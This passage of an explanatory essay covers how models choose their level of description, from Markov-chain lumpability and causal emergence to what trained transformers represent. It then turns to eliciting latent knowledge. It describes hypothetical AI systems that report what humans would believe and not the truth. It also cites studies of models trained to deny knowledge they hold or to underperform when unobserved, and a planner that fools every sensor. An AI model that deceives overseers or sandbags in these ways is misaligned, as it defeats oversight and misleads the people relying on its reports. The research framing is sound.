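| Predicts the picture | Three classes, fake-feed states merged |
| Most effective information, in bits | All four states |
| Most effective information, as a share of the maximum | Feed status |
| More information after 20 steps, diamond or feed | Feed status |
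| Right effects on the picture of stealing and faking | Three classes, fake-feed states merged |
| The same, with repairs allowed | All four states |
| Reward for the picture, no actions | Three classes, fake-feed states merged |
| Reward for the diamond, no actions | Diamond status |
| Readable from both camera and weight sensor | Diamond status if the feed is certainly true, otherwise nothing exact |
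| Reproduces the camera's readings | Three classes, fake-feed states merged |
| Reproduces the weight sensor's readings | Diamond status |
| Reproduces both sensors' readings | All four states |
| Markov blanket around the diamond | A boundary that includes feed status |

Much of the disagreement in this table is only apparent, because many rows use the same procedure. Predicting the picture, rewarding the picture and reproducing the camera's readings all start by separating states with different pictures, then split groups until the result is lumpable, so they have to agree. Rewarding the diamond and reproducing the weight sensor's readings start from the diamond instead, and they agree with each other for the same reason. The results of three classes and two classes are both correct because they answer different questions.

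Closure alone doesn't contradict either answer, because the seven lumpable groupings include every grouping that the table selects.

The conflict with causal strength is harder to remove. The score does not depend on which variable anyone wants to predict or protect, so it selects feed status for both the diamond's owner and the camera's manufacturer. This is compatible with the task-based view if Hoel claims only that feed status has the most reliable dynamics for its size. The two conflict if he claims that feed status is the right level for modelling this vault, and the owner then has good reason to prefer the task-based view.

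Prediction and shared information also disagree when both sensors are available. Both criteria then use the same observables, but prediction requires all four states, while no exact natural latent exists. Prediction needs everything that affects any reading, whereas shared information includes only what every sensor reveals. A security team trying to detect a tampered feed would want the prediction criterion. The shared-information criterion suits people who need a common vocabulary, although here it would give them no exact term for the diamond.

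There is a single answer only if the observables, the allowed interventions and the reward are fixed first. Adding the weight sensor to the observables, allowing repairs as interventions, and moving the reward from the picture to the diamond each changed the selected model. The modeller must also want the coarsest model that preserves all three exactly. That model is unique because any two lumpable groupings that preserve them have a common coarsening that is also lumpable and preserves them.

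### The cost of searching

Nobody could check every grouping of a large system. Fortunately, finding the coarsest exact one doesn't require this. The procedure that separated the fake-feed states works in general: start with the distinctions that must survive, find a group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, split it, and repeat until no such group remains. According to *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018), the best algorithms need time proportional to

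(m + n) log n

where n is the number of states and m the number of possible transitions. For a million states with ten transitions each, this is about 220 million basic steps, times some constant.

But a system with only 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and one with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. The algorithm is fast relative to the length of the list of states, but that list quickly becomes too long to write down as variables are added.

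Allowing small errors makes the search harder. Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, let the modeller adjust each state's transition probabilities by a total of up to ε before looking for an exact grouping. They prove that deciding whether this can produce a model with k states is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even when k is five. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains* (2018) shows that the search is also NP-hard when the smaller model doesn't have to come from a grouping, and the task is to decide whether any chain with k states lies within a set distance of the original.

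Merging the most similar states first is unreliable because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. State A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being equally close to C. In one of Kiefer and Tang's examples, merging one similar pair requires an adjustment of only ε, while merging another requires more than a quarter. Their polynomial-time methods instead check how much adjustment each merger would need. After i rounds, the total adjustment is at most i times the limit for one round. In experiments on slightly perturbed systems, these methods recovered the structure of the original groupings, but they aren't guaranteed to find the smallest model.

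In the vault, allowing a tolerance can remove important information. With ε = 0.095, a modeller can merge all three states that show the diamond and keep only the picture, which then changes to an empty vault with probability 0.0475 at each step. Starting from "present, true", this model gives a probability of 0.61 that the next ten pictures will all show the diamond, but the true probability is 0.48. At step ten, knowing the full state rather than just the current picture would improve a one-step forecast by only about 0.03 bits on average. A modeller who judged the error in bits might well accept the merged model, and would then lose the only variable that records tampering.

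The search for the causally strongest level, by contrast, has no required distinctions to start from. For their 40-state networks, Jansma and Hoel used a greedy search that samples different routes from fine to coarse instead of scoring every grouping. *Causal Emergence 2.0* offers two ways to estimate the possible gain without searching. The simpler one is an upper bound equal to one minus the score of the finest description. For the vault, this bound is 0.193, four times the actual gain of 0.048 from moving to feed status.

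The other method uses the singular values of the transition table, which measure how much the table stretches or shrinks different patterns of numbers. It leaves out the largest and subtracts the average of the rest from the second largest. For the vault, the estimate is 0.068, which is closer but still about 40 per cent too high. Neither method identifies the grouping that produces the gain, so a modeller would still have to search for it.

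## What trained networks keep and drop

Training gives a neural network its grain by adjusting the weights to reduce an error, without anyone searching through groupings. Researchers then have to work out which distinctions the trained network makes. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, because researchers know every state and rule that produced it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

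Many of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words or arbitrary symbols, and gives a probability for each possible next token. At each position it has a long list of numbers, called its activity, which each layer updates in turn.

To predict a process with hidden states as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each state, and these probabilities make up a belief state. For example, when the light on boiler 2 has just gone out, the boiler is certainly on standby. If the light stays off for another step, the belief becomes 80 per cent standby and 20 per cent idle. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and for some processes the possible beliefs form a fractal.

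Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on one such process, Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. They fitted a linear probe, which estimates the belief from weighted sums of the 64 numbers in the last layer. The estimates reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences and fitted the probe again, the pattern disappeared, so the shape did not come from the probe alone.

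Mess3 is an easy test because its beliefs and its next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so a network that kept only its forecast of the next symbol would also pass. The paper's second process is a harder test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit has even odds whatever the first one was, but an observer needs to remember the first to predict the third.

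The transformer kept distinctions of this kind. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities. But the full pattern appeared only in the combined activity of all the layers. The last layer, which only has to produce the next forecast, didn't contain it.

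### Keeping the parts separate

If a world consists of several independent processes, a network can represent them jointly or one by one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single token with 432 possible values. Nothing in the data marked the parts. Each process needs two numbers to describe the belief about it, so the two options are

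- one joint belief: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions
- five separate beliefs: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity. Wider networks with ample room for the joint belief gave similar results. The representation also stayed factored, with the parts kept separate, when each process depended on the outputs of those before it. But the paper used only processes whose beliefs match their next-output probabilities, so it doesn't show that a network also separates information it will need only later.

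Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, but the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine. Beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and representing them separately is no longer exact. At every noise level, the networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The early representation was therefore simpler than the data justified, which suggests that training itself favours separate parts.

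The parts can also influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the actions of two simulated agents that respond to one another. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Writing a different belief about one agent into the network's activity moved the forecast about 98 per cent of the way to the one the new belief implies.

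In another experiment, agents passed messages around a circle. With five agents, representing the beliefs separately takes at most 40 dimensions, while representing them jointly can take 59,048. The networks' activity closely matched the prediction for separate beliefs.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tried leaving one agent's actions out of the data. In the process they used, an observer who sees both agents can keep separate beliefs, which take eight dimensions. If either agent is hidden, the observer has to track a joint belief of about 22 dimensions. The average for the trained networks also rose, from 16 dimensions to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Coarser data produced a larger model, as we would expect from the example of the light on boiler 2.

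Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as two agents in feedback, whether or not two agents produced it. The results above therefore do not show that transformers discover where one agent ends and the next begins. Ehrlich and colleagues also leave open which division a transformer would favour when a process can be divided into parts in several ways.

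### Language models and short windows

Large language models can also predict a hidden process they were never trained on, if the prompt contains enough of the process's output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed. For each model and process, a linear probe on the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they wrote a different belief into the activity at the last ten positions, the model's forecast moved towards what the new belief implies.

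Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in the study, typically made forecasts about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A separate readout fitted to the model's activity usually did better than the model's output, so some of the information in the activity did not reach the forecast.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that language models predict from a short window of recent tokens instead of tracking beliefs over the whole sequence. They compared 12 models with standard prediction methods on 75 processes, then examined Qwen-3-1.7B more closely. Of the approximate methods they tested, a predictor that uses only the last few tokens had the strongest effect when its forecasts were written into the model.

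The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a short window often contains nearly everything that matters. For the pump that runs in two-minute bursts, a single 0 in the log reveals its state, so the last four readings are enough to determine the state 75 per cent of the time, and the last ten are enough 97 per cent of the time. A model that used only the last ten readings would almost always forecast as well as one that tracked its belief from the start.

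Dai and colleagues found that writing the ideal belief into Qwen's later layers also changed the forecast, so their experiment doesn't rule out belief tracking, but it does show the danger of relying on probes. In a process where the belief depends on a long history, a probe could read the belief from the first three layers, but replacing all activity there at the current position did not change the forecast as intended. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe worked well but every such replacement failed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) likewise warns that a probe can reconstruct information the model never learned as a separate variable. It tests a recovered state by swapping in activity from sequences in the same state and from sequences in a different one.

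### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict well and still lack the variables a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

To test how the network adapts to new tasks, the researchers then trained it further on small data sets whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network's model were based on those quantities, it should generalise in similar ways to orbits where those quantities are similar, but it often did not.

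They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

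Part of this failure may come from the data. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because gravity pulls a heavier planet proportionally harder, so it accelerates at the same rate. Training a network to predict paths therefore does little to make it represent that mass. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas also left out the distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the network's design caused the failure. In a simplified version of the task, they gave the transformer continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions it could see. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit:

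| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An approximation from mechanics helps explain the first row. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration (force per unit of mass) to predict the next one, while a network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. The network with the longer window also made more accurate forecasts, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise in any one position.

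So two networks trained on the same orbits with the same objective represented different variables. Both sets are real features of the orbits, and either is enough for prediction. The difference would matter if another star passed close by, since the planet would leave its ellipse but still obey the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar cases. Their evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show whether the network would use the force when learning a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

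### Lost details

The original orbit network had also lost some of the detail in its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear map from the network's tokens to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

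In a smaller experiment with points on a wave, they found that the error in this map follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to offset. Up to a point, a modeller with limited data can get a more detailed map by recording positions more coarsely.

The board game Othello gives a different example of lost detail. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on records of 20 million games to predict the next move, and all of them mostly chose legal moves. When the researchers then trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

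All five types also tended to treat different boards alike on new tasks if the boards had the same legal moves. Pre-training on the game lowered the transformer's score for telling different boards apart, from 0.84 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70. Grouping boards by their legal moves would not meet Shalizi and Moore's standard, because two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later. The networks may still contain more information about the board than they use, since earlier researchers decoded the board from the activity of Othello networks.

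In a model that reconstructs images, the error measure determines how much each omission counts. Suppose a picture of the vault has 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the diamond covers 8 by 8 of them. If the model leaves out the diamond and gets those pixels wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error rises by 0.00024. Getting the brightness of the whole picture wrong by 0.02 adds 0.0004. A model without room for both would therefore have a lower error if it tracked the lighting, even if the owner cares only about the diamond. Training the model to predict a reward for the diamond would reverse that priority.

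The length of the training clips also affects what a model learns to remember. If a guard stands in front of the diamond for 20 seconds and every clip lasts 10, no clip shows the diamond both before and after the guard blocks it, so remembering that it is there never reduces the training error. A model could produce convincing 10-second videos without learning to represent hidden objects for longer than that.

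Chu and colleagues treat simulating many steps as a separate capability from predicting one, and the orbit experiments show why. When Liu and colleagues trained their network without noise in the data, it made only small errors at first. But each prediction became part of the input for the next, so the errors grew until simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding moderate noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct small errors and made long forecasts much more stable.

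### Do different networks agree?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, partly because training favours simple solutions. If they are right, the grain of a capable model would depend less and less on who built it.

Some evidence supports this. Image networks with different designs develop similar detectors for edges and curves. The six language models that Balcells and colleagues studied come from three developers, and probes found belief states in all of them. Shai and colleagues also found signs of separate parts in recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running memory from one token to the next. The edge and curve detectors are weak evidence, though, because edges and curves are close to the most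 efficient way to encode any ordinary photograph. Sharing these detectors is little reason to expect that networks would also classify the same things as dogs.

The orbit experiments count against a strong version of the hypothesis, since changing the length of the window changed the variables. So do the results of a simple task from Vafa and colleagues, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. All five types of network chose only legal moves. But they were also scored on whether they gave the same answer to different histories that end at the same position, and there an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 while the transformer scored 0.48. Networks can therefore learn equally good behaviour from the same data and still group histories differently. These networks are small, however, and a defender of the hypothesis can say that it concerns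 much more capable ones.

Another objection is that networks may agree because they learn from similar human records. Most large networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at scales people can see and about things they chose to record. Two networks trained on photographs of rooms might both lack a variable for carbon monoxide, but their agreement would not show whether the gas was there. Comparing image networks with language models only partly avoids this problem, because people mostly write about the same world they photograph.

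Defenders reply that the differences should disappear once models learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. More varied data would help, but people also built the instruments that collect it and decided where to point them. Comparing networks trained on data from different physical scales would be more informative, such as one trained on the motion of individual molecules and another on pressure and temperature. The theory of natural latents predicts agreement only about information available in each part of the data, so it gives no reason to expect these two networks to share everything.

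### Levels in the data or levels set by training?

The evidence so far suggests that the data limit which levels a network can find, while the objective, the network's design and the choice of observations determine which of those levels it represents. The force and the ellipse were both present in the data, and the length of the network's window determined which one it represented more accurately. The data's limits can be loose, since the networks trained on noisy tokens used separate beliefs early in training that the process did not strictly allow.

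These studies mostly do not test the effect of changing the objective alone. A variation on the five-process experiment could do so by having every network read the same tokens, but counting only the outputs of two processes in the training error for some of them. Those networks should still keep beliefs about all five processes, in about ten dimensions, if networks find the levels in their data whatever the objective. If the objective determines what they keep, they should keep beliefs about only the two processes, in about four dimensions.

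The researchers would have to probe both each trained network and an untrained one of the same design, because even an untrained network carries traces of its recent input. They could also use the method of Vafa and colleagues and train each network on a small data set about one of the ignored processes. A network that had kept a usable belief about that process should learn the new task faster than an untrained one.

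The same design could then vary the window length, the network type, and which outputs appear in the data, one at a time. If the process responds to actions, the researchers should also vary which controller chooses them, because a model learned from one controller's records may cover only that controller's routine, as Baltieri and colleagues explain. If the networks kept the same variables through all these changes, that would be good evidence that the levels are a property of the data. If the variables kept changed with the objective, even in wide networks with plenty of data, a designer who wanted a model to keep some variable would have to make the training depend on it.

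## Whether the variables people care about survive

To make training depend on a variable, a designer must first work out which variable it should be. This is difficult for much of what people value, such as someone else's happiness, because these variables are part of how people understand the world, and a learned model may divide the world up differently.

### Goals that refer to an old model

The problem goes back at least to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an agent whose goal refers to states of a model that it later replaces. Suppose the agent learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model. The agent then can't tell which states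 satisfy its goal.

A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designer cares about the region's actual temperature, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

De Blanc instead looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values:

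U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U_old(old state)

A search selects φ and a map in the opposite direction so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. This is similar to bisimulation, but approximate.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map between the old and new models from ten runs matched each end to its counterpart and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other cell had a value of 0.

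This goal was easy to transfer because the agent can see the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given that cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. It isn't obvious that the middle cell should count at all. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when the new model has time steps of a different length.

### The pointers problem

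Wentworth raised a similar worry about people's values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of the things people value are latent variables in their own models. They want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they can care about people they will never meet. The problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to these latent variables, and to explain what makes a correspondence correct. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

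Asking people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a genocide happens in a distant country in several of those worlds but appears in only some of the pictures, the person will mark down only the worlds where it is visible, and the system may learn to prefer genocides that go unreported.

The system could ask the person to rank actions instead, but the person would have to predict what the actions would do. Some actions might not fit into the person's model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Observing people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because the system can't learn from them how much people value things they can't affect.

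Wentworth concludes that an AI system using a human's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables that the human's values depend on.

### Two reporters for the same predictor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get such variables out of a trained network. The example of the diamond and the tampered camera comes from their thought experiment, in which an AI system operates the vault's security equipment. The system's predictor takes in camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

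Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a copy or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering, but the video may not show it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

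Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

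The translator and the simulator give the same answers unless people misjudge a case, as they do when a theft is too well hidden for them to detect. That is also when the owner most needs the right answer. Labelling mistakes in training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong in a predictable way, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

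Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

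The second theorem does not show how likely a simulator is, and it does not cover methods that select reporters by their internal workings. It also assumes that the agent and the developers share a list of variables, so dishonest reporting is possible even if every human concept has an exact counterpart in the model.

### Telling the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favour the translator by its structure. One was to penalise complexity, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor describes the world as atoms or fields, the translator may have to be very complex to find the people in a room. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler.

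They also considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. A translator could stop as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while a simulator would normally have to wait for the finished video. This penalty can fail if a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal, because the predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone, and a simulator can answer first. Penalising the amount of computation the reporter does seemed more promising to them, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, but they didn't find a version that always works.

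A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds with identical video. A simulator, which relies on the video, can't do this. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the colour of the thief's shoes. A follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, examines how a prediction arises. A predicted image of a diamond should have a different cause inside the model when the camera is rigged. An alarm that detects this difference might not need a full translation into human concepts, but it could also go off for unusual causes that are harmless.

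Experiments so far have tested easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test. Its models underperform when they predict that the overseer doesn't know the answer, and otherwise comply. The strongest model resisted elicitation much better than earlier test models. In both studies, the hidden knowledge concerns things that people already have concepts for. The experiments therefore test whether people can elicit what a model represents, but not whether its variables can be translated into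 human concepts.

### What grain and boundary remove

No reporter can recover a distinction that the model has lost. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the same possibilities using two sets of features, one belonging to a human and one to another model. It defines a translation as a linear function that always turns the model's description into the human's. If two possibilities have the same description in the model's features but differ in something people care about, no function, linear or otherwise, can do this.

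A harm is absent from a model if the model's state is the same with and without it. It is entangled if the state changes, but a harmless difference could have produced the same change. It is recoverable if a finer reading of the model, using some function of its full state, identifies it. Changing the grain can move a harm from one of these categories to another.

Suppose a heating company serves 1,000 similar homes. Under one plan, every home is at 20 degrees. Under another, 990 homes are at 20.1 degrees and ten are at 10.1. Both averages are 20 degrees, so a model that keeps only the average omits the harm to the ten households. If the homes lose heat at the same rate, the average is also enough to predict its own future value and the total demand for heat, so the closure criterion gives no reason to add detail.

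Adding the standard deviation would help a little. It is about 1 degree under the second plan, but it would also be 1 degree if half the homes were at 19 and half at 21, so it can't be used to distinguish the harm from ordinary variation. Keeping every home's temperature, or just the lowest one, would reveal the harm.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI system makes long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles that never mention individuals' beliefs or preferences. They expect it could still predict what individuals would say, so information about those people would be recoverable in principle. But the translation might be so complicated that training produced a human simulator instead.

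A long time step can hide an event that ends before the next reading. Suppose a fridge normally keeps a vaccine at 5 degrees, but a fault cools the vaccine to −2 for ten minutes, and freezing ruins it. A model that records the temperature once an hour could record 5 degrees before and after the fault, so the freezing would be absent from its record. A model that records hourly averages would record 3.8 degrees for that hour. A steady, harmless 3.8 degrees would give the same average, so the freezing is entangled with harmless cooling.

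Because the damage is permanent, the model can represent it without a finer time step. A variable for whether the vaccine still works would change at the next hourly step and stay changed. The model would then record the loss, but an agent that plans in one-hour steps couldn't prevent it, because it has no action that could stop the freezing after three minutes.

A boundary can remove variables by leaving part of the world out of the model. For example, an AI system might manage a building and send reports to its owner, using a world model that covers the building but not the owner. A true report and a misleading one then have the same effect on everything in the model. If the model records both the report and the state of the building, a finer reading can recover whether the report is false. But it can't recover whether the owner believed the report, because the model doesn't include the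 owner.

If a world model represented what people care about only by the owner's approval, it could not distinguish a good plan from a deceptive one that merely sounds good, because the owner might approve either. The guarantee in *Containment Verification* (2026) covers only what passes through a checked set of actions, and it deliberately excludes deception and manipulation.

One argument for leaving the owner out of the model is that a planner with no variable for the owner's beliefs can't search for ways to change them. But training could still reward reports that happen to mislead the owner. If the model also omits the training process, it can't represent how current reports affect later training, and anyone who uses the model to check the system will miss that influence.

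The simulations that Rosas and colleagues propose for testing AI agents have a similar limit, because they only have to reproduce the agent's interface. Suppose a robot releases a pollutant that harms people downstream and never affects anything the robot senses. The smallest such simulation has no variable for those people. A tester who cares about them has to add the harm to the list of outcomes.

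### Familiar concepts or alien ones?

The optimistic view is that capable models will keep most of the variables people care about, because human concepts track real patterns. In Wentworth's example, examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could discover the pattern and find it useful. This is the intuition behind natural latents.

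A second reason for optimism is the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which implies that an agent that can achieve many goals must have an accurate model of the states those goals refer to. A system that people ask to guard, move and clean diamonds will need to distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. Language models also provide some direct evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a claim was true even when the text was misleading.

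Christiano and colleagues argue that a model trained for prediction keeps whatever predicts best and, in the worst case, may discard every familiar concept. They worry that it will use messy variables that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold with much less computation than any system that could also explain the folding to a biologist. They doubt that the mismatch will be as simple as people thinking in terms of solid objects while an AI system models atoms.

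They presented this as a possibility a safe method should be able to handle, not as a forecast. They were also unsure how much it mattered, and put its share of the remaining difficulty at 5 to 50 per cent.

For objects such as diamonds, the optimists seem to have the better argument. Diamonds have many effects, and a predictor that lost track of them would make mistakes. The argument is weaker for variables with few measurable effects, such as whether a patient really consented to an operation or only signed the form. It doesn't apply to concepts like ghosts, which match nothing in the world.

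Even for diamonds, and even in the optimistic case where the human concept survives in the model, training can find a reporter that reads a different variable. "The diamond is in the vault" and "people will think the diamond is in the vault" are both robust variables, and a system that predicts both theft and human behaviour needs both.

### More sensors and more demanding objectives

The simplest remedy is to measure more. A sensor in each home would reveal the ten cold ones, and a thermometer that recorded its lowest reading would reveal the frozen vaccine. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a system that searches over complicated plans may find one that fools every sensor. They also think it is bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

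A designer can also use a sensor only during training. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a robot that has to keep a pan from overheating. A world model trained only on ordinary camera images failed to capture the pan's temperature, and the safety controller built on it did not reliably lift the pan. A second model also received only camera images, but during training it had to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its controller's behavior suggested that this model had better captured how lifting the pan reduces the danger.

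This is encouraging because the finished robot doesn't need an infrared camera. But the method works only if ordinary images contain some clue to the temperature, and if someone knows in advance that temperature matters and can measure it. No instrument measures happiness or consent, so a designer would have to train on human judgments instead. Those judgments contain mistakes that a model can learn, so the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies.

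*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to get past the limits of human judgment by training a model on evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind it faces. At deployment, the developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator was used in training, so the method depends on the model generalizing as intended from the evaluators it was trained on.

### Linked levels and models that people specify

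Keeping several levels of description would let a company plan with the average temperature and check individual homes when necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests linking models of this kind, as science links fluids to molecules, atoms and elementary particles. The links should be sound, meaning that the coarse model has to allow for everything the detailed system might do. A sound hourly model of the fridge would have to allow for the possibility that the vaccine froze between readings. It might give false alarms, but it wouldn't miss a harm that the detailed model allows.

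The linked levels are part of the paper's larger plan. An AI system would come with a world model, a safety specification written in that model's terms, and a verifier that proves either that the system meets the specification or that the chance of it failing to do so is below some limit. The world model must be fine enough to express the specification, so people first state what matters and then choose the grain, which reverses the usual order. In one of the stronger versions, human experts audit the whole model.

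People are the hardest part to model. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour probably can't be both highly accurate and easy to understand. The paper suggests listing the behaviours each person might show and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This avoids having to predict what each person will do, but if the list is wide enough to trust, few plans may be provably safe.

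To the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, the paper gives three replies. One is that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this is 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. But ε is hard to estimate. A model of a heated room with no variable for carbon monoxide could predict every temperature correctly, so testing its predictions would give a very low estimate of ε.

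The second reply is that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to audit such a model, which is what the pessimists fear. The third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

Writing the specification can also bring back the original problem. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a very detailed model of the advice's effects. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. It could also use a simpler measure in place of harm, but that measure may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it.

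*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but notes that they remain hard to build. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, is working on tools for such models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved so fast that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

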